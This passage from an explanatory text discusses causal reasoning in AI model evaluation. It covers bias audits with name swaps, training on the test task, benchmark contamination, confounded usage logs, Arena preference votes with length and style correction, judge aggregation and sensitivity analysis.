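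Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that calling an act discriminatory both describes it and judges it wrong. She concludes that detecting discrimination requires an account of what the racial categories mean in society and a moral theory of fair treatment, neither of which a causal effect can supply.

Studying perceived race instead of race doesn't fully answer this objection. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that people often don't perceive race separately from other relevant features. For example, a police officer may see a gesture as threatening partly because the man making it is Black. Asking how the officer would treat a white man who seemed equally threatening would leave out race's influence on how threatening the man seems.

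In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger argues that none of these three approaches explains how researchers test for discrimination, even in a simple résumé audit. He starts from the signal, which in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit was the applicant's name. We can understand a change of name without imagining the same applicant with a different race.

This is a good reply for the experiment, because the callback gap is a causal effect of the names regardless of what race is. But Kohler-Hausmann's objection still limits what a negative result can show. A lending model might ignore applicants' names but reject people from poor neighborhoods where mostly Black families live. It would pass a name test but could still treat those families unfairly.

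### From a name to a group

The claim an evaluator can make depends on what changed:

| Design | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Swap one name for another | An effect of these names |
| State the group | An effect of the label |
| Reword the question in a dialect | An effect of the wording, whatever group the model infers |
| Swap many names and check what the model infers | An effect of perceived identity, under further assumptions |
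| Compare real users from two groups | A gap between the groups, but not its cause |

To move from names to perceived identity, the evaluator has to know how strongly the names change that perception. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, calls this the racial "first stage". If names affect answers only through perceived race, then

effect of perceived race = effect of names on answers / effect of names on perceived race

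Suppose a model infers that 30% of users with Black names are Black, and that no users with white names are. If Black names lower the share of favorable answers by 3 points, the effect of being perceived as Black is −3/0.3 = −10 points. This calculation fails if names also affect answers through class or age. It would also fail for the effect of AAVE on OLMo, because OLMo's answers changed without any measured change in perceived race.

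Group membership is broader than a name or a dialect, because members use different cues and many use none that a model would detect. Suppose 20% of a group's users write in a dialect that lowers the rate of favorable answers by 5 percentage points, and no other cue matters. The average drop across the group is then 1 point. Reporting the 5-point dialect effect as the effect of race would overstate that average, and a test that varies only names would not detect it. The 1-point figure also excludes differences in what the groups ask about.

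Using several names makes it less likely that one unusual name determines the result. Suppose the effect on the answer varies across names within a group, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With two names per group, the estimated gap between groups has a standard error of 3 points, even if the evaluator runs each name a million times. With 50 names per group, the standard error falls to 0.6 points.

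However, adding more names doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. Fifty Black names that all suggest poverty would give a precise estimate of the combined effect of race and class. To separate the two, the evaluator can include names like Jabari and DaQuan, which are about equally likely to belong to a Black person but suggest different classes, and do the same for white names. Explicit labels and dialect have different side effects from names, so if all three cues give results in the same direction, a quirk of one cue is a less likely explanation. If the results conflict, the evaluator should report each one separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because an average could hide a problem that affects only people who write in a particular dialect.

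## How does unequal preparation for a test affect model rankings?

A benchmark score can reflect preparation as well as ability. Even when two models answer the same items, one developer may have trained its model on thousands of similar questions, while the other model's training included almost nothing in that format. The scores don't show which model would do better if both had been trained on such questions.

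In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such practice training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. They don't consider it cheating. It is like doing practice exams, whereas leakage is like seeing the answer key, because the test's own questions and answers get into the training data and the model can recall them.

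### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention practices that may amount to training on the test task around then. Newer models may also have used more computing power, so the researchers fitted the formula

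accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + noise

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the value of log C below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

The newer models' lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking.

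After the fine-tuning, models trained with more computing power still scored higher. The fine-tuning mostly helped older models, some of which had previously scored no better than chance.

### Creating the gap on purpose

To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger old models on the task data. The copies then led the originals by slightly more than newer models had led older ones. When the researchers gave both groups the same further training, the difference disappeared. Task training can therefore produce a gap of this size, but this doesn't prove that the newer models got their lead in the same way.

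Changing the answer format provides more direct evidence. In MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. A cloze prompt leaves out the list, and the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on the cloze versions of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, but when the researchers turned these into multiple-choice tests, newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared in cloze format.

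Leaked answers can't easily explain this pattern, because the questions stayed the same and only the format changed. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more. There was no such comparison for GSM8K.

### What the causal claim assumes

The paper's title says that training on the test task confounds evaluation, but the causal diagram in its appendix makes this training a mediator:

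```
newer model → task training → accuracy
newer model → computing power → accuracy
computing power → task training
newer model → accuracy
```

Task training can be a mediator or a confounder, depending on the question. If we ask why newer models score higher, task training is a mediator because it is one of the reasons. If we ask whether newer architectures are better, it confounds the comparison, as in the earlier example of newer and older model families.

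Nobody outside the companies can observe how much task training most models have had. The researchers therefore treat their fine-tuning as an intervention that sets it to the same level for every model. This requires several assumptions:

- Fine-tuning a finished model has the same kind of effect as practice during its original training. In support of this, a classifier that saw only computing power and accuracy could hardly tell fine-tuned older models from newer ones. It was right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
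- Practice eventually stops helping, and the fine-tuning reaches that point. Otherwise, a model that started with more practice would still be ahead.
- Accuracy depends on computing power and the other factors in the way the formulas state.
- The diagram leaves out no important common cause. For example, a rich company might use more computing power and also clean its data better.

Under these assumptions, task training gave newer models 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The direct effect of being newer, apart from task training and computing power, was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The direct effect on GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so newer models could have an advantage of up to about 6 points there.

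Equal training also reduced the newer models' lead less on some harder benchmarks, by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Both remaining leads were statistically significant. The practice questions may have been too different from the test questions. Most had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro's options to four, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

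Developers trained these models between 2021 and mid-2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show that practice explains the higher scores of models released since then.

### Do rankings agree after equal training?

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including some from the later Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They used 24 benchmarks that have training examples separate from the test items. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples, a procedure they call train-before-test.

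They then measured how similarly two benchmarks rank the models with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and −1 when their rankings are exactly reversed. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in opposite orders 24% of the time on average before the training and 12% after it.

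Fine-tuning could have favored the same models on every benchmark, which would make the rankings agree more without making them more accurate. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models before any fine-tuning by how well they predicted texts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. This ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the shared ranking seems to reflect something the models already had before fine-tuning.

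However, the smallest model had only 70 million parameters, so much of the agreement may come from large models beating tiny ones. Such comparisons don't help much in deciding which of two similar models is better. The researchers also excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning, which probably makes the method look more reliable than it would be on an arbitrary benchmark.

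### Performance now or potential later

One objection to train-before-test is that it measures how well models perform after fine-tuning, rather than as released. Suppose model E scores 70% as released and 75% after fine-tuning, while model F scores 60% and 80%. A company that will use the model as it is should choose E, and one that will fine-tune it should choose F. Zhang and colleagues accept the objection and recommend reporting both kinds of score.

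A company that plans to fine-tune a model can't rely on the scores of models as released alone. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) finds that benchmarks such as MMLU correlate only weakly with how well base models do on open-ended tasks after further training. This finding is also a reason for caution about train-before-test, because most of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple-choice tests.

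A more serious objection is that the extra training may erase a real advantage. Suppose a developer made a model good at mathematics by training it on many mathematics problems, and an evaluator then trains rival models on 600,000 such problems. If the rivals catch up, it may be because they learned mathematics too, not because the first model had only learned the test format. A customer who uses the models as released would still benefit from the first one, so for that customer the extra training over-adjusts the comparison. The cloze results suggest that the lead on MMLU was mostly due to format, but we have no similar evidence for GSM8K.

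The method also has practical limits. Some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Fine-tuning the 56 models in the first study took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, compared with 400 hours for all the testing. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks if rankings on one benchmark carried over to others. They also want benchmark creators to publish training data.

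### Practicing without an answer key

On reasoning tasks, the choice of training data can change a model's score by more than the differences an evaluator wants to measure. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

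They propose letting each model practice on the benchmark's questions instead, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers:

1. The model practices on a single question with a known answer, so that it learns what kind of response the test requires.
2. It then answers each test question 32 times. The method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it.

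The second step doesn't use the answer key. Changing the single question in the first step shifted accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1 point.

Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions further trained in reasoning. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models were given the same practice, the lead almost disappeared. Versions based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage.

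Some of the shrinkage may come from different test settings, because the original scores came from other papers. In a separate comparison of Llama models on MATH500, practice raised the base model's score from 0.6% to 40.5%. The reasoning version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which practice shouldn't normally cause. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length.

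Models that practice on the test questions might learn only how to answer those questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel let models practice on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same, so the models hadn't just adapted to particular questions. They could still have become better at mathematics in general, so this method may also erase real advantages that some models had over others.

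Majority voting only works if a model's most common answer is a useful guide to the correct one. On a medical benchmark, one model that skipped the first step ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Wang and Heckel consider voting unsuitable for code, because agreement among programs isn't a reliable sign that they are correct. In a test with one small model, the method used 6.6 times as much computation as ordinary evaluation, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

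### Test questions in other words

Practice is hard to distinguish from leakage when the training data contain a reworded test question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call this soft contamination. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

Researchers searched all of the later training data and 1% of the initial training data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the CodeForces programming problems they checked. Standard filters, which look for matching text, each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates.

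To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table includes MuSR, a reasoning benchmark.

| Training | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
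| MBPP, none | – | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on items it hadn't practiced as on those it had, but it didn't improve on the related benchmark. This suggests that it learned something specific to MuSR, although it scored close to chance on the related benchmark, which may have been too hard to show any improvement. On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates also raised the score on the related benchmark, so it seems to have taught more general programming skills. Semantic duplicates had little benefit on a third benchmark, ZebraLogic.

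With a more realistic amount of duplication, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unpracticed MuSR items than copies trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, about 6 of those points arose because the clean copy got worse during training. The amount of duplication was partly hypothetical, because Spiesberger and colleagues had found no natural duplicates of MuSR and estimated it from MBPP.

These results show that duplicates of some test items can also help a model with the rest, so removing known test items from a score may not be enough. Equal training might correct for this by giving every model the same benefit, but the study didn't test that.

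### Equal training doesn't remove leaked answers

Giving every model the same practice before a test doesn't remove the advantage of a model that has already memorized some of the answers. Suppose two models would both get 70% of unfamiliar items right after equal training, but one has memorized the answers to 30% of the test. That model will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, a 9-point lead due entirely to memorization.

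Leakage is still a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four recent base models by letting them continue writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test items, including 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% and zero.

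The researchers then counted every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell from 78.0% to 76.5%.

This penalty is too harsh for estimating ability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the items could still earn it points, so it answered about 97% of those correctly. That could reflect real ability or memorized items that the test failed to detect, so the adjusted ranking may also be wrong. New items that no model could have seen would be better evidence.

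Changing familiar tasks can also help, but a lower score on the changed tasks may mean that the models overfitted to the original tasks or that the changed tasks are harder. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier test with 89 modified software tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, so Kimi led on both versions.

### Models with the same base

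Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few base models, and they inherit much of their ability. This can create a false link between two skills:

```
instruction following ← base model → mathematics
```

Suppose one base model is good at following instructions and solving mathematics problems, and another is bad at both. If developers release 50 versions of each, the two skills will be strongly correlated across the 100 models, even if improving one never improves the other. Comparing only versions of the same base model removes this source of confounding.

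*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* analyzes more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, controlling for the base model. It explains their scores with three underlying abilities in a causal chain, from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematical reasoning. This order depends on assumptions, including that scores are a linear combination of the abilities. Versions of the same base model can also differ in their later training data, which could improve several abilities at once. A more direct test would be to train some versions specifically to follow instructions and check whether their mathematics improves.

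Sharing a base model also matters when developers compare training methods. If one method produces a 75% score from a strong base and another produces 65% from a weak one, the difference may come entirely from the bases. Subtracting each base model's own score can mislead. For the Llama model that rose from 0.6% to 40.5% with practice, almost any training that taught it the format would have looked like a huge improvement. A fairer comparison applies both methods to the same base model and includes a third copy that only gets practice with the test format.

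## Can usage logs and preference votes rank models?

A company that offers several AI models has a log of what its users asked, which model answered and how they rated the answer. Unlike most benchmark items, these queries come from the people the company wants to serve. But usually only one model answered each query, and the user or router that picked it didn't do so at random.

If the reason also affects the rating, it is a confounder, as task difficulty was in the earlier router table. Frauen and colleagues describe this problem for a router that balances quality against factors such as speed, where the outcome could be a preference score minus a penalty for slow answers.

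Confounding is harder to remove when users pick the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who prefers concise prose, and who may both choose a model known for it and rate that model's summaries more highly:

```
model ← taste for short answers → rating
```

Suppose half of all users like short answers and rate a terse model 90 out of 100, while the other half rate it 50. Its average over all users would be 70. But if 90% of the people who choose the model like short answers, its average in the usage log would be 86.

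### When is the recorded prompt enough?

Adjusting for the prompt removes the confounding if, among queries with the same recorded information, the choice of model was unrelated to how well each model would do. A router that uses only the prompt meets this condition. If it also uses the user's subscription, the log must include that too. The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that the router sometimes sends similar prompts to different models.

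The condition usually fails when people choose the model, because their tastes and skills aren't in the prompt. It also fails if users try a second model after the first gets a query wrong, since the second model then gets harder queries. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough in practice. They add that people may be less likely to rate especially difficult or long examples, which can distort a ranking even if the model was chosen at random.

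### Inverse-probability weighting and the doubly robust estimator

If the recorded information is sufficient, a company can weight each outcome by one over the probability that the model would get that query. This is called inverse-probability weighting:

value of model a = (1/n) Σ outcome / probability of choosing a

The sum covers the queries that model a answered, and n is the number of all queries.

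In the first router example, the router sent the small model 80% of the 100 easy queries and 20% of the 100 hard ones. The model solved 72 of the 80 easy queries and 10 of the 20 hard ones, so its success rate in the log was 82%. The weighted estimate of its score on all 200 queries is (72/0.8 + 10/0.2)/200 = 70%.

Another approach is to predict the model's chance of success on every query, including those it never received, and average the predictions. The doubly robust estimator starts with this average and uses the weights to correct it:

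average prediction + (1/n) Σ (outcome − prediction) / probability of choosing a

Suppose the predicted success rates are 90% for easy queries, which is right, and 70% for hard ones, which is too high, so they average 80%. The small model received 20 hard queries and solved 10, four fewer than the predicted 14. Each of these four missing successes counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the correction is −20/200, or −10 percentage points, and the estimate is again 70%.

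The estimator also works if the predictions are right and the probabilities are wrong. In the last column below, the company mistakenly believes that the router sent half of each kind of query to the small model.

| | Right probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong predictions | 70% | 76% |

Weighting alone would give 82% with the wrong probabilities. The combined method is called "doubly robust" because only one of its two parts has to be right. Frauen and colleagues recommend a related approach, double machine learning, which uses flexible prediction models for both parts and limits how much their errors affect the estimate.

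None of these methods can fix the terse model's rating of 86. If people with different tastes send the same prompts, the prompts can't be used to correct for taste.

### Adding an experiment and replay

Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining the log with two other sources. One is a small experiment in which chance decides which model answers. The other is replay, which means running every model again on stored prompts. The procedure has three steps:

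1. Use the ratings from the experiment to estimate r(x, m), the average rating that users who send prompt x would give to answer m.
2. Replay each model on the stored prompts to see which answers it produces.
3. Score those answers with r and average the scores for each model.

In the log, the people who see the terse model's answers are mostly those who like short answers. In the experiment, everyone who sends a given prompt is equally likely to see them, so r reflects the tastes of all users and gives the terse model 70. Replay shows how often each model would produce each kind of answer. Together, r and replay determine each model's value without any assumption about how users chose models in the log.

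The log can't replace the experiment, because a larger log would only estimate the 86 more precisely. But once we have the experiment, the log can help reduce error. For example, we can train a prediction model on the log to learn that users dislike invented facts, and then use the experiment to correct for taste.

Jin and Syrgkanis write that their method needs both the experiment and replay. But their theorem covers only models in the experiment, and each model's average rating there is already an unbiased estimate. Replay mainly helps when ratings are scarce. With 20 models and 100 ratings, each model has about five ratings of its own, but r can use all 100.

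### Where the assumptions fail

Replay must produce the same answers as live use, so the company must store everything that influenced the model, such as the documents it retrieved. The experiment must include the kinds of answers that appear in replay, and its prompts must resemble the target mix. An experiment in which only enthusiasts volunteered would not be representative.

The model must affect the rating only through its answer. This condition fails if users see a brand they trust, or if one model responds more slowly.

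The most restrictive assumption is that a user's unrecorded traits don't affect the answer once the prompt and model are fixed. This is plausible for a single question, but Jin and Syrgkanis state that it generally fails in multi-turn conversations. A programmer who gets faulty code might spot the bug and ask for a specific fix, while a beginner would only write that the code doesn't work, so the final answer depends on the user's skill as well as the model. Replaying the programmer's second message with another model makes little sense if that model's first answer didn't contain the bug. The method therefore doesn't cover long chats or coding sessions, which many companies care about most.

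### Results for summarization and coding

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the log and the experiment. For summarization, they had 20 systems summarize 48 difficult news articles and a language model judge the summaries. They simulated four types of user who weighted faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness differently. Each method had to recommend the best system for each new article. The table shows each method's regret with 20,000 log entries. Regret is the average loss from imperfect recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

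| | 20 experimental ratings | 200 experimental ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The pooled method minimizes a weighted sum of the prediction errors on the log and on the experiment, with the weight selected by testing on held-out experimental data. Across 48 settings, its regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone and 8.8% for the experiment alone.

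These differences may be partly noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet with 20 ratings its regret was 0.0170 when the log had 2,000 entries and 0.0140 when it had 20,000. That gap is larger than any gap between methods in the table. The good results for the log alone suggest that the simulated confounding did little harm, so this benchmark provides little evidence about how misleading a real log could be.

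With 800 experimental ratings, the doubly robust correction reduced the log-only method's typical error in the systems' average scores from 0.048 to 0.031. But with 100 ratings, it raised the experiment-only method's error from 0.109 to 0.250. The correction was very noisy because, with 20 systems, it counted each rating 20 times.

The coding test used real software issues, with one stored solution from each coding agent for each issue. The best method depended on how much weight the score gave to whether a solution worked. When that weight was zero and the score covered only qualities such as the solution's size and focus, the best method was to learn useful features from the log and fit the ratings on the experiment alone. When the weight was above about 0.25, another method did better. Most of the gaps between the two best methods were tiny.

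Both tests used real answers but simulated logs and experiments, so they compare ways of estimating r and don't check whether the assumptions hold for real users. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomized trial before a company acts on the results.

### Votes between anonymous models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids the problem of users choosing their favorite model. A user enters a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, described the platform, it had collected over 240,000 votes. It turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

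P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b))

where β_a and β_b are the two models' strengths. This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of an item.

Companies can still select which models to publish results for, even when voters can't see the models' names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some companies privately tested many variants and published only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. The arena's operators replied that they invite every company to submit models, and that it isn't unfair if one company chooses to test more than another.

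The reply doesn't address the bias that comes from picking the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes for the chosen variant would remove this error. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in September 2025 to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if Arena had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough votes from after its release. But a company that tests many variants can still find the one voters really like best, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

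Unequal sampling mainly makes some scores more precise than others, although companies can also use the extra data to train models for the arena. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to common kinds of battle, which widens the margins of error and produces more ties.

The mix of prompts can change too. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in which it had replaced the user's model with two randomly chosen ones. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder and more often involve coding, so a model that is good at coding could rise in the rankings without improving.

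### Controlling for length and style

Voters and AI judges often prefer long or well-formatted answers. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, has a GPT-4 model compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the result would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

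log-odds of winning = model + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction

The last term reflects how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length counts little more than a large one. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted chance of winning over all instructions.

To test the correction, they asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

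| Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The range shrank from 41 to 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. In another test, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the model's target length. Neither result proves that the correction failed, because asking for a shorter answer can also make a model leave out something useful.

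The correction raised a GPT-4 version from June 2023 by 20 places and lowered a Mistral-based model, whose answers were more than twice as long, by eight. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement just short of statistical significance. The arena didn't correct for length at the time, so the higher correlation is evidence that the AI judge favored long answers more than people did, but not that people are wrong to prefer them.

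Chatbot Arena introduced its own correction, called style control, in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. They divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02 and 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

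GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMSYS (2024), which ran the arena at the time, reported that on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama rose to third.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the idea to emojis and emotional tone. In August 2025, the arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. This change implies that style control had become the default. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for loading time, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

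### Does the correction remove a real benefit?

Length is a mediator here, so these corrections estimate a direct effect and leave out any benefit of fuller answers. The direct effect is useful if a developer may have padded answers to impress a judge or if a buyer will limit length anyway, but not if a company will use the model as released. Adjusting for loading time has the same drawback, because people have good reason to prefer a faster model.

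Even the estimated direct effect may be wrong, because something else can affect both length and quality. Li and colleagues give the example of explanations with step-by-step reasoning. Suppose a model includes such explanations in half its answers and wins 80% of those votes but only 50% of the others, for an overall win rate of 65%. If only the answers with explanations are longer than the opponent's, the regression attributes the whole advantage to length and lowers the win rate to about 50%. But voters may have wanted the explanations and not cared about length.

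An experiment could test whether length itself wins votes. The evaluator would pad some short answers without adding information, shorten some long ones without losing any, and randomly show voters either the original or the edited version. People would have to check that the edits left the information unchanged. If padded answers win no more often than the originals, length itself isn't why longer answers win. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and say they want to run randomized trials.

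In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji did something similar with deliberately flawed answers. Their raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That preference is harmful for a user who needs correct facts, and correcting for length alone wouldn't show whether an answer is true.

The regression can also inflate the win rate of bad answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The win rate was 3.7% before the length correction and 25.9% after it, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

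Some adjustments don't have this problem. In votes from ordinary chats, Arena found an advantage for the answer on the left and corrected for it. A model doesn't influence which side its answer appears on, so the correction doesn't remove any real benefit of the model.

### When several judges share a bias

Since AI judges often disagree, as in the Arena-Hard study, evaluators sometimes average the scores of several judges. This reduces independent errors, but not errors the judges share. If ten judges all overrate long answers by one point, the average score for long answers will also be one point too high.

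Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from such shared biases without any correct answers. They assume that a few hidden factors, one of which is quality, influence many judges at once. They start from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how closely two judges agree once the other judges are accounted for, and split it into two parts:

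inverse covariance = S − L

S contains the direct links between particular judges, and most of its entries are zero. L contains the effects of the hidden factors. CARE treats the strongest factor in L as quality and weights each judge by how strongly that factor affects it. A second version handles yes-or-no judgements and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups whose remaining errors should be independent, then uses the patterns among the groups to recover the factors.

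Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges of up to 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest error reduction they highlight, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote. On the same dataset, its error was only 9% lower than that of a simple average (0.623 against 0.686).

One of the two versions had the highest accuracy on five of six classification or preference datasets, but it was not always the same version. On a dataset of Reddit preferences, the second version reached 69.5% and the first 54.3%, below the 62.6% of a majority vote. An evaluator without correct answers might not know which version to use. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the better version agreed with people 58.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a simple average.

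CARE was also less sensitive to superficial changes. Adding emojis or formatting moved its scores by 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.51 for the average. When answers consisted only of a phrase such as "Solution", a majority vote accepted 56% of them as correct, while CARE accepted 37%.

CARE depends on quality being the strongest factor the judges share. If they respond more strongly to length, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most biased judges the most weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a concern. Their proof for the first version also assumes that the hidden factors are independent, which is doubtful if better answers tend to be longer. CARE therefore can't determine whether a longer answer won because of its length or its content, and the evaluator still needs the experiment with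 edited answers.

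## How can an adjusted comparison be checked?

Every adjustment assumes that the evaluator has recorded all the important confounders, and they cannot verify this with any data. But they can calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result, and look for signs that one exists.

Suppose a software company uses an old and a new model to answer support queries. A router picks the model mainly by query difficulty, but support staff sometimes override it without recording why. The company expects future queries to be 60% easy and 40% hard, so it uses that as its target mix.

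| | Easy queries solved | Hard queries solved | All queries in the log | Target mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 440 of 500 (88%) | 870 of 1,500 (58%) | 65.5% | 76% |
| Old model | 1,200 of 1,500 (80%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 72.5% | 68% |

The new model trails by 7 points in the log but leads by 8 after standardization. The company has to decide how much to trust the 8-point lead.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

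Sensitivity analysis answers this question. Suppose experienced customers are 20 points more likely to get their problem solved, whichever model answers, and the log doesn't show who is experienced. If 60% of the new model's queries come from experienced customers, they add 0.6 × 20 = 12 points to its score. If only 20% of the old model's queries do, they add 4 points. The difference is 8 points, so the two models could be equally good. For a yes-or-no feature like this one,

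false gap = effect of the feature on success × difference in its frequency

To explain an 8-point gap, a feature that changes success by 20 points must differ in frequency by 40 points among queries of equal difficulty.

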